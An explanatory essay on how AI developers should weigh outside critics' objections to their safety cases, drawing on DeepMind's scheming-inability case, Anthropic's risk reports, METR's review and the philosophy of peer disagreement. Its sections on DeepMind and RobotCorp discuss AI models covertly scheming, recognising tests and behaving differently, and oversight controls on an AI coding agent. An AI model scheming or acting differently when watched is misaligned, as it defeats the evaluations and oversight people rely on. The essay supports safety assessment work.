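# How AI developers should respond to outside experts' criticism of their safety cases

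## What a safety case is and who criticises it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company that builds or runs the system writes it for whoever decides whether the system may go into service. Since 2025, some of the companies that train the most capable AI models have published such arguments about their own models, and outside researchers have published objections.

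The practice developed largely in British industry. Operators of nuclear plants in Britain must keep a safety case as a condition of their licence. After the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit one, and regulations made this a legal requirement in 1992. The railways followed in 1994, and the Ministry of Defence asks its contractors for safety cases too. In all these industries, the operator has to explain why its own plant, run in its own way, is safe enough, and the regulator looks for flaws in the explanation.

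That arrangement appealed to people working on AI, since nobody has a checklist that makes an advanced model safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggested safety cases as one way to do this. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.) In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case much as the older industries do, as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Researchers still disagree about whether the method works for AI. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply it to advanced AI, because engineers who try run into unsolved scientific problems almost at once.

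### A small invented case

Suppose a company wants to release a chat model, M, and worries that somebody might use it to break into a hospital's computer network. Its safety case could be as short as this:

| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim (the conclusion the case exists to establish) | Releasing M through our app does not unacceptably raise the risk of a break-in at a hospital. |
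| Sub-claim 1 | M could add seriously to that risk only if it could carry out a break-in from start to finish. |
| Sub-claim 2 | M cannot carry out a break-in from start to finish. |
| Evidence for sub-claim 2 | In 50 attempts on a copy of a hospital network, M never reached the patient records. |
| Assumptions | The copy is no harder to break into than a real hospital. Our testers got the best out of M. The M that customers use is the M we tested. |

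The top-level claim fails if either sub-claim fails, but the two are not equally well supported. The company tested sub-claim 2, while sub-claim 1 relies on somebody's judgement about how attacks happen. Sub-claim 1 would be false if M could get a half-skilled attacker past the one step that was stopping them.

The test is also weaker than it looks. A model that succeeds on average once in twenty attempts would still fail 50 in a row about 8% of the time (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08), and with thousands of users, that success rate would produce many successes. A real safety case may also leave its assumptions unstated, in which case critics have to supply them before they can dispute them.

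Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has much the same structure. Its top-level claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes the two claims DeepMind makes to support this. The first is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and its circumstances. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, and DeepMind offers the model's results on stand-in tasks as evidence.

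The argument's logic makes the claim about what scheming requires easier to refute than the claim about Gemini. A critic can refute the claim about scheming by describing a single believable route to severe harm that needs only one of the two abilities, but refuting the claim about Gemini requires showing that the model has both.

### Safety cases, risk reports and system cards

Much of what AI developers publish about safety is not a safety case. A system card, for example, is issued with a new model to describe it and, usually, to report its test results. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists strategic deception, scheming and sabotage as what the evaluator examined for the system card of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, in comparison with other recent OpenAI models. Results like these could serve as evidence in a safety case, but a developer writing a system card doesn't have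 to draw any conclusion from them and can leave them out. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the system card did not mention safety testing before release, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out, and readers could not tell whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests or had not reported them.

Anthropic publishes something closer to a safety case, which it calls a risk report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) was practice for the "affirmative case" that company policy committed Anthropic to writing once a model passed a certain capability threshold. The report explains that it has a different name because it estimates the existing risk, rather than arguing that Anthropic had reduced risk to a level fixed in advance. It puts that risk at "very low, but not completely negligible".

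A critic of a safety case only has to show that the risk may well be above the agreed threshold. A risk report of this kind has no threshold, so a critic has to argue that the estimate is wrong or that the evidence cannot support an estimate that low.

Risk reports have since become routine at Anthropic. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to explain in each report how its models' capabilities, the specific ways they might do harm and the safeguards against those harms fit together. It also promises to assess the overall level of risk and say whether the benefits justify it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyses an earlier version of the policy, the reports come every three to six months.

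In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misaligned models in high-stakes settings consists largely of eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 3, that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed, has four sub-claims. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, an assumption that authors tend to leave unstated. A list of limitations follows, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Critics can attack a document with this structure in the same places as a safety case, even if it has a different title.

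OpenAI is further behind in publishing safety cases. It publishes safety reports with each major launch, according to David Robinson, who led the writing of them until he resigned and is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could soon make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and leave out internal and public deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. By November, OpenAI was referring to "our safety cases" as things it already had, and had agreed to show documentation from them to one outside assessor.

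Google DeepMind published its full argument about scheming, but Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether anyone had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or it was a research exercise. It is worth finding out how a safety case was used before criticising it. An objection to a research exercise contributes to research, but if the company relied on the argument to release a product, the objection bears on whether the product should be out.

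### Why the author's own judgement is not enough

The usual reason for wanting outside criticism comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who raised it as an objection to safety cases themselves in a 2011 paper on their use in regulation. She argued that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe and interpret ambiguous evidence the same way, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson proposed that engineers instead search for ways the system could do harm.

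Barrett and colleagues also say that developers have conflicting incentives, a problem that needs a different remedy from confirmation bias. Confirmation bias affects even honest authors, and a colleague with a different assignment can correct some of it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says OpenAI's guidelines require someone from another team to write a dissent report on each safety case, looking for its gaps, and the training team to answer it. Anthropic had an internal team review its pilot report. But internal reviewers work for the same company as the author, and that company gains if the model ships. Only a reviewer whose income does not depend on the answer avoids this conflict, and that condition is hard to meet when Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, as The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent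 reviews* reported.

Critics have biases too. A researcher who looks for flaws in a safety case will tend to find them, and a paper that reports a serious flaw gets more attention than one that reports none. So although developers' bias is a good reason to have outside critics, it is a poor reason to believe any particular critic.

### What the critic is allowed to see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the developers' reasons they cannot publish everything: some of the evidence would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. But the commercially sensitive facts are often the ones a critic needs. Critics therefore work from one of three positions.

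Most critics have only public documents and what they can learn by using the model. This report calls them outside critics. Barrett and colleagues were nearly in this position. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's case. Their only contact with the company was some clarification of what the top-level claim meant, before they began, and an invitation to comment on a draft near the end. The published case did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own definition.

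A reviewer with access sees selected non-public evidence, usually under a confidentiality agreement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports this way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists material carried over from an earlier review: a copy of the report under review that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers also try to mark where non-public evidence shaped their conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The contract determines what a reviewer may say afterwards, and Reuters saw one that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without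 the developer's consent.

The third position, employee-like access, is new. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators fall into the lower two of its three access tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. This report counts both groups as reviewers with access.

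Working inside a company does not settle whether someone is an insider or an outside reviewer. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work as embedded assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that their access is nothing like an employee's: the engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Apollo's team cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. Under these terms, the assessors look more like outside reviewers with unusually good access. There is no agreed standard for deciding the matter, as Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

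### Two questions to keep apart

Any criticism of a safety case may be about either of two things. Is the conclusion true? And does the published evidence establish it?

In the example of model M, a critic might discover that the server holding the patient records was switched off throughout the test, so no attacker could have reached them. The 50 failures would then establish nothing about M, although M might still be hopeless at breaking into networks. Alternatively, the test might have been sound, but the company might have retrained M afterwards and released the new version without telling anyone. The published case would look just as good to a careful reader, but its conclusion could be false.

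Anyone can assess whether the published evidence supports a safety case's conclusion, because everything needed to do so is public. Whether the conclusion is true may depend on records that only the developer holds. A developer that answers an outside critic with "our internal data confirm the result" may well be right about the conclusion, but it has not answered an objection about what it published.

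Bowman and colleagues report that METR and the internal review team both endorsed the assessment of risk in Anthropic's pilot report but doubted some of the arguments and evidence offered for it. Both had seen evidence that was not in the report. A reader who had only the published text could reasonably have shared their doubts without endorsing the assessment.

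## Working out which part of the case an objection attacks

Written critiques usually run several complaints together. Suppose a security researcher writes to the company behind model M, the chat model in the invented hospital example. She says that fifty attempts are too few to show anything, and that the copied network had no employees to trick, though tricking an employee is an obvious way in. She adds that a student who can manage every step of a break-in except writing a convincing fake email could get that email from M. She also asks what "unacceptably" means. Running another 500 attempts would address only her first complaint.

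The developer does better to split the message into separate objections and find the claim, assumption or piece of evidence that each one disputes. It can then work up through the argument to see what would fail if that objection were right. The complaint about fifty attempts disputes the evidence for sub-claim 2, that M cannot carry out a break-in from start to finish. The point about missing employees disputes the assumption that the copy is no harder to break into than a real hospital, which also supports sub-claim 2. The student is a counterexample to sub-claim 1, that M could seriously increase the risk only by carrying out the whole break-in. The question about "unacceptably" concerns the top-level claim.

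By working upward, the company also learns where to start. The top-level claim needs both sub-claims, so if the researcher is right about the student, the company would have no argument for releasing M even if it proved sub-claim 2 beyond doubt.

When a safety case gives several separate reasons for the same conclusion, an objection to one of them does less damage. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote a practice safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write code for its robots, which work alongside people. They kept Google DeepMind's argument that the model lacks the ability to scheme, and added physical limits on the robots and checks on the agent's code. Many objections that would have defeated DeepMind's argument on its own mattered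 less to the combined case. But extra safeguards help only if they don't all fail for the same reason, and the paper lists the possibility of such a shared failure as an open doubt about its code checks.

### Rebutting and undercutting objections

Something looks red to you, so you believe it is red. Then you learn that all the lights in the room are red. You have lost your reason for thinking it is red, but you have no reason to think it is another colour, because red things also look red in red light.

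The example comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock developed Chisholm's idea into a theory of "defeaters" and distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater, such as the red lights, is a reason to doubt that the usual connection between the evidence and the conclusion holds in this case.

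Safety engineers have adopted this vocabulary. They use "defeater" for any reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for building such cases more rigorously, describes undercutting as evidence too weak to justify the confidence required, and rebutting as evidence that contradicts the claim. Others use finer categories. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), an argument that the evidence is unreliable is an "undermining" defeater, and "undercutting" covers only flaws in the inference. The finer categories help locate the fault but make little difference to the reply, since the developer needs better evidence or a better argument either way.

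DeepMind's case depends partly on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which it infers that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. As evidence, DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no formal threat modelling and no worked examples, only a short paragraph arguing that companies' oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled saboteurs. It called this argument an intuitive analogy. This objection is undercutting because it challenges the evidence for the claim and leaves open whether the claim is true. The same claim can also attract the other kind of objection.

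They also looked for counterexamples that would rebut the claim. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. Both were accidents at other companies, so they are poor evidence of how often Google's controls would miss such a change. But DeepMind had claimed that severe harm *cannot* happen this way, so one good counterexample is enough to rebut it.

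The two objections call for different replies. DeepMind could answer the undercutting objection by doing the threat modelling and publishing it. Modelling would answer the CrowdStrike objection only if it showed why the same thing couldn't happen at Google. Otherwise, DeepMind would have to weaken the claim.

Refuting a sub-claim does not refute the claim above it, though. Suppose the researcher is right about the student, but M's app has a filter that reliably stops it from writing fake emails. Then sub-claim 1 is false and the company's argument has failed, but the release may still be safe for a reason the company never wrote down. So a successful rebuttal of a sub-claim usually acts as an undercutting objection to the top-level claim, because it removes the company's support for that claim without showing that the product is dangerous.

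### Scope, definitions and reporting

Many objections don't fit Pollock's scheme well, because they concern what the claim means, what it covers or whether the developer has described its own results correctly.

A scope objection is that the claim doesn't cover the situation people care about, and it can be made without disputing any facts about the model. DeepMind's case for Gemini applied to "internal deployment". The outside reviewers could not tell whether that meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. They also could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory that an agent would have. The RobotCorp paper describes the same difficulty from the position of a would-be customer. DeepMind could assume that Google's oversight was in place, but a customer who buys the model does not get that oversight.

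Objections to definitions are worth settling early, because until the developer settles them nobody can tell which counterexamples count. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case had to define "severe harm" themselves, and they chose a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The Knight Capital loss, which they cite as an especially clear case, falls short of that threshold. RobotCorp's threshold for unacceptable harm was $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, and the Knight Capital loss was more than forty times that dollar amount. Vague terms can also skew the evidence. Barrett and colleagues object that "basic situational awareness" is so loosely defined that a developer could design or interpret its tests to get the answer it wanted.

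A reporting objection is a claim that the published text misdescribes a result. Such errors are often the easiest to fix but the hardest for an outsider to find, because finding them requires access to the underlying record.

| Kind of objection | Example against model M | What an adequate reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The student needs only one email from M. | Shows that this route doesn't work, or changes the claim |
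| Undercutting | A model that succeeds once in twenty tries could easily fail 50 times in a row. | Supplies evidence that would probably have looked different if the claim were false |
| Scope | The case covers the app, but the company also sells M to programmers, without the app's filters. | Extends the evidence, or says plainly that the claim excludes those customers |
| Definition | "Unacceptably" has no stated meaning. | States a threshold, then checks whether the evidence still meets it |
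| Reporting | M reached the records once, and a tester dismissed it as a glitch. | Corrects the sentence, then rechecks every claim that relies on it |

Sometimes a criticism, such as "This safety case is worthless", doesn't fit in such a table because it has no specific target. The developer can reasonably ask what the critic thinks is wrong and under what conditions. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defeater Cards* that nobody can evaluate or answer a challenge without its rationale and the assumptions behind it. The developer shouldn't use such requests to put critics off. If the rationale is obvious from the critique, the developer can write down the objection itself and check the wording with the critic.

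### How serious is it?

Once an objection has a target, somebody has to judge how much it matters. The evaluator METR used a simple scale in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026):

| Level | METR's definition, in short |
|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the key conclusion |
| Significant | Introduces meaningful uncertainty about the claim or a sub-claim, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion |
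| Critical | Severe enough that it is likely to affect the key conclusion |

All three definitions on the scale refer to the conclusion, and METR judged the conclusion using everything it knew, including evidence that Anthropic had not supplied. METR's finding of "no critical issues" therefore does not mean that Anthropic's argument held up. METR adds that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough.

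A developer using this scale should therefore rate each objection separately against the conclusion and against the argument it published. The RobotCorp paper does something similar within one case. It rates the worry that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour as high for the argument that the model cannot scheme, and as not applicable to the arguments that depend on checking its code.

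How far an objection should move a numerical estimate of risk is a harder matter, which these levels leave open.

### Keeping a register

Developers that receive more than a handful of objections need a list of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete, and its top-level claim as unsupported, until its authors have either dismissed each potential defeater or assessed its risk and openly accepted it as a residual doubt.

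Barrett and colleagues published a register of 18 defeaters for RobotCorp, giving the target, status and severity of each. Seventeen were still unresolved in some form. They say an open entry marks a place where the case needs more evidence or argument, and shouldn't count as evidence that the case will fail. They separately describe how they handled ten objections to RobotCorp's oversight of the agent. The entries below come from both lists and replace the original labels with a few plain ones.

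| Defeater | What it targets | Status | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may recognise a test and behave differently. | The test results behind the claim that it cannot scheme | Open | None yet; severity high for this part of the case |
| Harmful code may enter a product before anyone detects it. | The claim that RobotCorp can shut the agent down in time | Mitigated | Every change must pass review before it joins the codebase; if a problem emerges later, staff trace the agent's code and pull it from every build |
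| An approved requirement may itself be wrong. | The rule that all code must match an approved requirement | Partly mitigated, remainder accepted | The rule stays; the authors record the remaining risk and leave it to the requirements process and the physical limits on the robots |
| An AI works faster than people and produces far more code. | The assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on human staff | Superseded | The authors withdrew the assumption and substituted a target for the share of planted bad changes that the checks must catch |

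RobotCorp is fictional, and its authors say the evidence for the new controls has yet to be gathered, so the objection about late detection is "mitigated" only in the design. A real company should not close an entry on that basis. The acceptance is also provisional, because the authors say their case is too immature for a proper assessment of residual risk.

The most instructive entry is the superseded one, an assumption about oversight. The authors withdrew it because it specified no quantity and no measurement could have proved it wrong, which meant it offered no protection. Four objections had disputed that a human reviewer can outdo the agent, and all four lapsed with the assumption, so answering them one at a time would have wasted effort. The assumption stays in the document, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers can see what changed.

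Marking a defeater "accepted" takes no effort, so a careless or cynical developer could clear its whole register that way in an afternoon. Requiring each entry to contain more than that label helps prevent this. Gohar and colleagues surveyed 46 papers and drew up 16 requirements for recording a defeater, including who raised it and with what expertise, which version of the system it applied to, the reasoning behind it, its severity, the limits of any mitigation and the remaining risk. An entry should also name the event that would reopen it. One of their examples is the claim that a small drone can safely fly in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. An operator might accept that doubt for flights near the ground, but would have to review the entry as soon as anyone raised the height limit.

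Gohar and colleagues also propose keeping rejected objections, along with the exchange that led to each rejection, because auditors can learn as much from these as from accepted ones. They have tried the format on two case studies but have not yet run user trials, so it is unclear whether busy engineers would keep such records up to date.

### METR's review of the automated research argument

METR's review, published in May 2026, is a good example to practise on. It concerns the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about automated R&D, meaning AI models doing research and development largely by themselves. Anthropic worries that this could speed up technological progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or could let models with dangerous goals do enormous harm.

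Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low, based on a two-step argument. The first step was that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not at or very close to the point of fully automating research in key fields, with AI research serving as an early proxy for the others. The second step was that being short of this point was enough to consider the risk low for the time being.

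Most of the evidence for the first step had become weak. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic could rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The model still failed about half of a hard set of 45 software problems, and Anthropic thought that progress had been fairly steady over the past year, but had low confidence in that estimate. METR found that Anthropic relied primarily on the remaining evidence, a survey of 16 technical staff.

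The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance under 50%. Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report stated, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

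One of the five had never directly said "unlikely". Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In total, eleven people said "unlikely" at first, four said it after a follow-up, and one didn't answer the question.

METR did the splitting itself, sending Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements three weeks before it sent a draft of the review. It sorted them into problems of analytical rigour and problems with the information provided. By the kinds described above, they come out like this:

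| Objection | What it disputes | Kind | METR's rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. | The step from "cannot fully automate research" to "the risk is low" | Rebutting | Significant | Open |
| Anthropic gives no argument that automated AI research would pose risks before other dangerous fields do. | The use of AI research as a proxy | Undercutting | Significant | Open |
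| The lowest answer covers everything from 0 to 50%. | The survey as evidence of what the model cannot do | Undercutting | Significant | Open |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their work. | The same | Undercutting | Significant | Open |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk. | The same | Undercutting | Minor | Open |
| The survey's title and wording encouraged reassuring answers. | The same | Undercutting | Minor | Open |
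| Only 16 people answered. | The same | Undercutting | Minor | Open |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no. | The sentence reporting the result | Reporting | Significant | Correction expected |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements. | The description of the question | Reporting | Minor | Correction expected |

Five of the nine objections concern the survey's value as evidence, and fixing one would not resolve the others. The ratings make sense on this point, because the sample size matters less than the choice of answers. If a thousand people had all chosen "under 50%", Anthropic would still not know whether they meant 1% or 45%. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in any percentage. That would let staff express confidence, but METR would still doubt that their confidence was well founded, because it has run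 controlled trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity.

The force of the objection to the wording depends on how much the wording influenced the answers. The questionnaire's introduction described it to staff as one of the main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and the crucial question came under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this might nudge people towards low answers. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and nothing in them suggested strong pressure.

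The objection about acceleration rebuts the second step of the argument, because it describes how the danger could arise without full automation. Even a perfect survey would not answer it. METR describes a situation in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the overall direction. Research would not be fully automated, yet AI progress could speed up enormously, and the risks that Anthropic was worried about could grow with it.

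Anthropic's own text strengthens the objection. Later in the same chapter, Anthropic defines the capability that it thinks should trigger stronger safeguards across the industry as the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. It then judges that its models fall short, based on an analysis that dealt mainly with full automation. The survey did ask about productivity, and the median answer was a gain of 100%. Researchers who feel twice as productive have not necessarily doubled the pace of the field, but Anthropic should have discussed acceleration given that figure.

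METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it reached that conclusion on other grounds than the report's. It found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish the conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on that evidence alone. In its ratings of the individual claims, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, was "uncertain" whether that was enough to make the risk low, and still agreed with the top-level claim.

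METR relied on two pieces of outside evidence to reach its conclusion. It had run its own evaluation of Opus 4.6, which included measuring the length of software task the model could complete. The public had also been using the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic privately sent METR more material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but insufficient without the outside evidence.

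Evidence from the months of public use deserves some caution. Anthropic could not have cited it in February, and no developer can cite such evidence when deciding whether to release a new model. It is also better at ruling out full automation, which people would probably notice, than at ruling out a large speed-up inside a few companies. METR's verdict supports the belief that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect by the spring, but it gives much less support to the reasoning Anthropic used in February to call the risk very low.

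METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the review, and published a second version of the review to match. It expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered, and to add the word "modest". These changes would settle both objections to the reporting. The other seven objections, four of them significant, stayed in the second version. They include every objection to the survey's design and both objections to the structure of the argument. Anthropic's corrections would make its account of the evidence accurate without making the evidence any stronger.

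Anthropic returned to the question of acceleration in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company said Claude had made its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That at least addresses the route METR had pointed out. By then Anthropic's clearest evaluations had reached their ceiling and could no longer detect gains in capability, which made it harder to use testing to support the claim that its models could not do something dangerous.

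## How much an expert's objection should change the developer's confidence

The security researcher who wrote to the company behind M argued that fifty failed attempts show very little, because a model that succeeds once in twenty tries will fail fifty in a row about 8% of the time. Anybody can check this with a calculator, and the argument is equally good whoever makes it. Her letter also told the company that someone who knows about break-ins had read the safety case and thought it was wrong. That opinion is testimony, and its value depends on who she is and how she reached it.

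Most critiques mix the two. The researcher also complained that the copied network had no employees to trick, which the company can confirm by looking at its copy. She added that tricking an employee is an obvious way into a hospital. That claim rests on experience the company may lack, so it has to decide how far to trust her. If she also sells security audits, the company has some reason to discount her claim about hospitals, but not to doubt the 8%.

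In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) distinguishes two ways a layperson can judge between experts who contradict each other. Sometimes the layperson can follow an expert's premises and see that they support the conclusion, which Goldman calls direct justification. Otherwise the layperson has to infer which expert knows more from how the two argue. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows the subject better. Quick and fluent answers are weaker evidence, since a witness can be coached to give them.

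A journalist or official judging a dispute over a safety case may have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the experts' credentials. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for laypeople to try to settle such questions themselves, because experts have too large an advantage in training. But a developer employs its own specialists, who can usually check a critic's argument. When they can, discussing the critic's credentials doesn't answer the objection.

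### When the critic still disagrees

Suppose the company works through one of the researcher's arguments and thinks it has found a mistake, but she reads its reply and still disagrees. Should that make the company less confident?

Once the company has assessed the expert's argument, I think it should give her opinion only a little extra weight. Her opinion mattered because she probably had a good reason for it, and now that the company has seen the reason, counting her opinion as well would mostly count the same thing twice. But the company may have misjudged her argument, and her continued disagreement is evidence that it did. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well somebody has assessed the other evidence.

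Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give an equally competent person's dissent. On the conciliatory view, it should move you a long way towards that person's opinion. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a strong version of this view. Two friends who are equally good judges watch a close horse race, and one sees Horse A win while the other sees Horse B win. Elga thinks each should consider the other just as likely to be right. If you could reasonably be 70% confident in your own judgement whenever the two of you disagreed, then after a long series of races you would become almost certain that you were the better judge, without learning any of the results. That would be absurd, because you would have learned only that the two of you often disagreed.

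Elga's rule does not always require splitting the difference. You apply it by asking what chance you would have given yourself, beforehand, of being right if this sort of disagreement arose, setting aside your reasoning on the disputed question. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, you and a friend divide the bill for a modest dinner, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280. You would have said in advance that if your friend's answer struck you as absurd, your friend had probably made the mistake, so you can stick with $28. But a company can't use its view that the researcher is wrong about sub-claim 2 as evidence that she is unreliable, because sub-claim 2 is what they disagree about.

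On the steadfast view, somebody who has assessed the evidence correctly may keep their conclusion when an equally competent person disagrees. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) defends a moderate position between this and the equal weight view, on which both opinions count equally. Kelly's main objection to the equal weight view is that the evidence itself no longer affects the answer. If two people share evidence that justifies only 30% confidence in a hypothesis, but they misread it and are 70% and 90% confident, the equal weight view makes 80% the reasonable answer. A developer and a friendly reviewer who both overestimate the evidence for a safety case could reassure each other in the same way.

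Kelly still thinks that people who are right should take others' disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently judges it unsound. Kelly thinks the mathematician should become somewhat less confident after the first colleague and much less confident once the whole profession has rejected the proof. How much the opinions count depends on how strong the original evidence was and how many competent people have assessed it.

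This debate is still open. *More hope for conciliationism* says that the conciliatory view has received mostly negative attention since its early defenders proposed it. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that because many competent philosophers reject the equal weight version, anyone who believes it has to become less confident in it.

A developer doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle how people should respond to disagreement. Elga and Kelly both hold that a competent critic who remains unconvinced should usually lower your confidence somewhat. On the steadfast view, only the side that assessed the evidence correctly may hold firm, and in a real dispute each side thinks it did. Kelly compares higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable your reasoning is, to knowing that you are drunk. Your reasoning may be flawless, but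 you should still trust it less. Commercial pressure is a similar but weaker reason for a developer to doubt its own reasoning.

So the researcher's testimony adds nothing on the 8%, which the company can verify completely. It counts for more on how hospital staff respond to fake emails, since she may know a lot about that without being able to write it all down. It also matters if several competent people have read the company's reply and none of them accepts it.

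A developer could abuse a loophole in Elga's rule. Elga observes that people rarely regard their political opponents as equally good judges. His character Ann thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion either. A developer could use the same reasoning to discount anyone who thinks AI companies are reckless. But whether fifty attempts are enough has little to do with a person's general outlook on AI. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree on the arithmetic, so a developer should not discount a critic's judgment on a narrow technical question because of her broader views on AI.

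### Putting a number on an objection

Suppose the company is 95% confident in sub-claim 2, that M cannot carry out a break-in from start to finish. In odds, that is 19 to 1. The company then hears that the researcher disputes the claim, but has not yet read her reasons. To work out what this news is worth, it has to estimate two probabilities:

- If the claim is false, how likely was she to object? Say 0.6, because she could have missed the problem.
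- If the claim is true, how likely was she to object anyway? Say 0.2.

The likelihood ratio is 3 here (the first number divided by the second), meaning her objection is three times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. The company divides its odds of 19 to 1 by this ratio and gets about 6.3 to 1, or an 86% probability that the claim is true.

Now suppose she has no access to the company's data. The published evidence would look thin to her whether or not M was dangerous, so she might object with probability 0.4 even if the claim were true. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the company should be 93% confident. Her objection is weaker evidence only because she is more likely to raise a false alarm, since the company still thinks she is just as likely to object if something is wrong.

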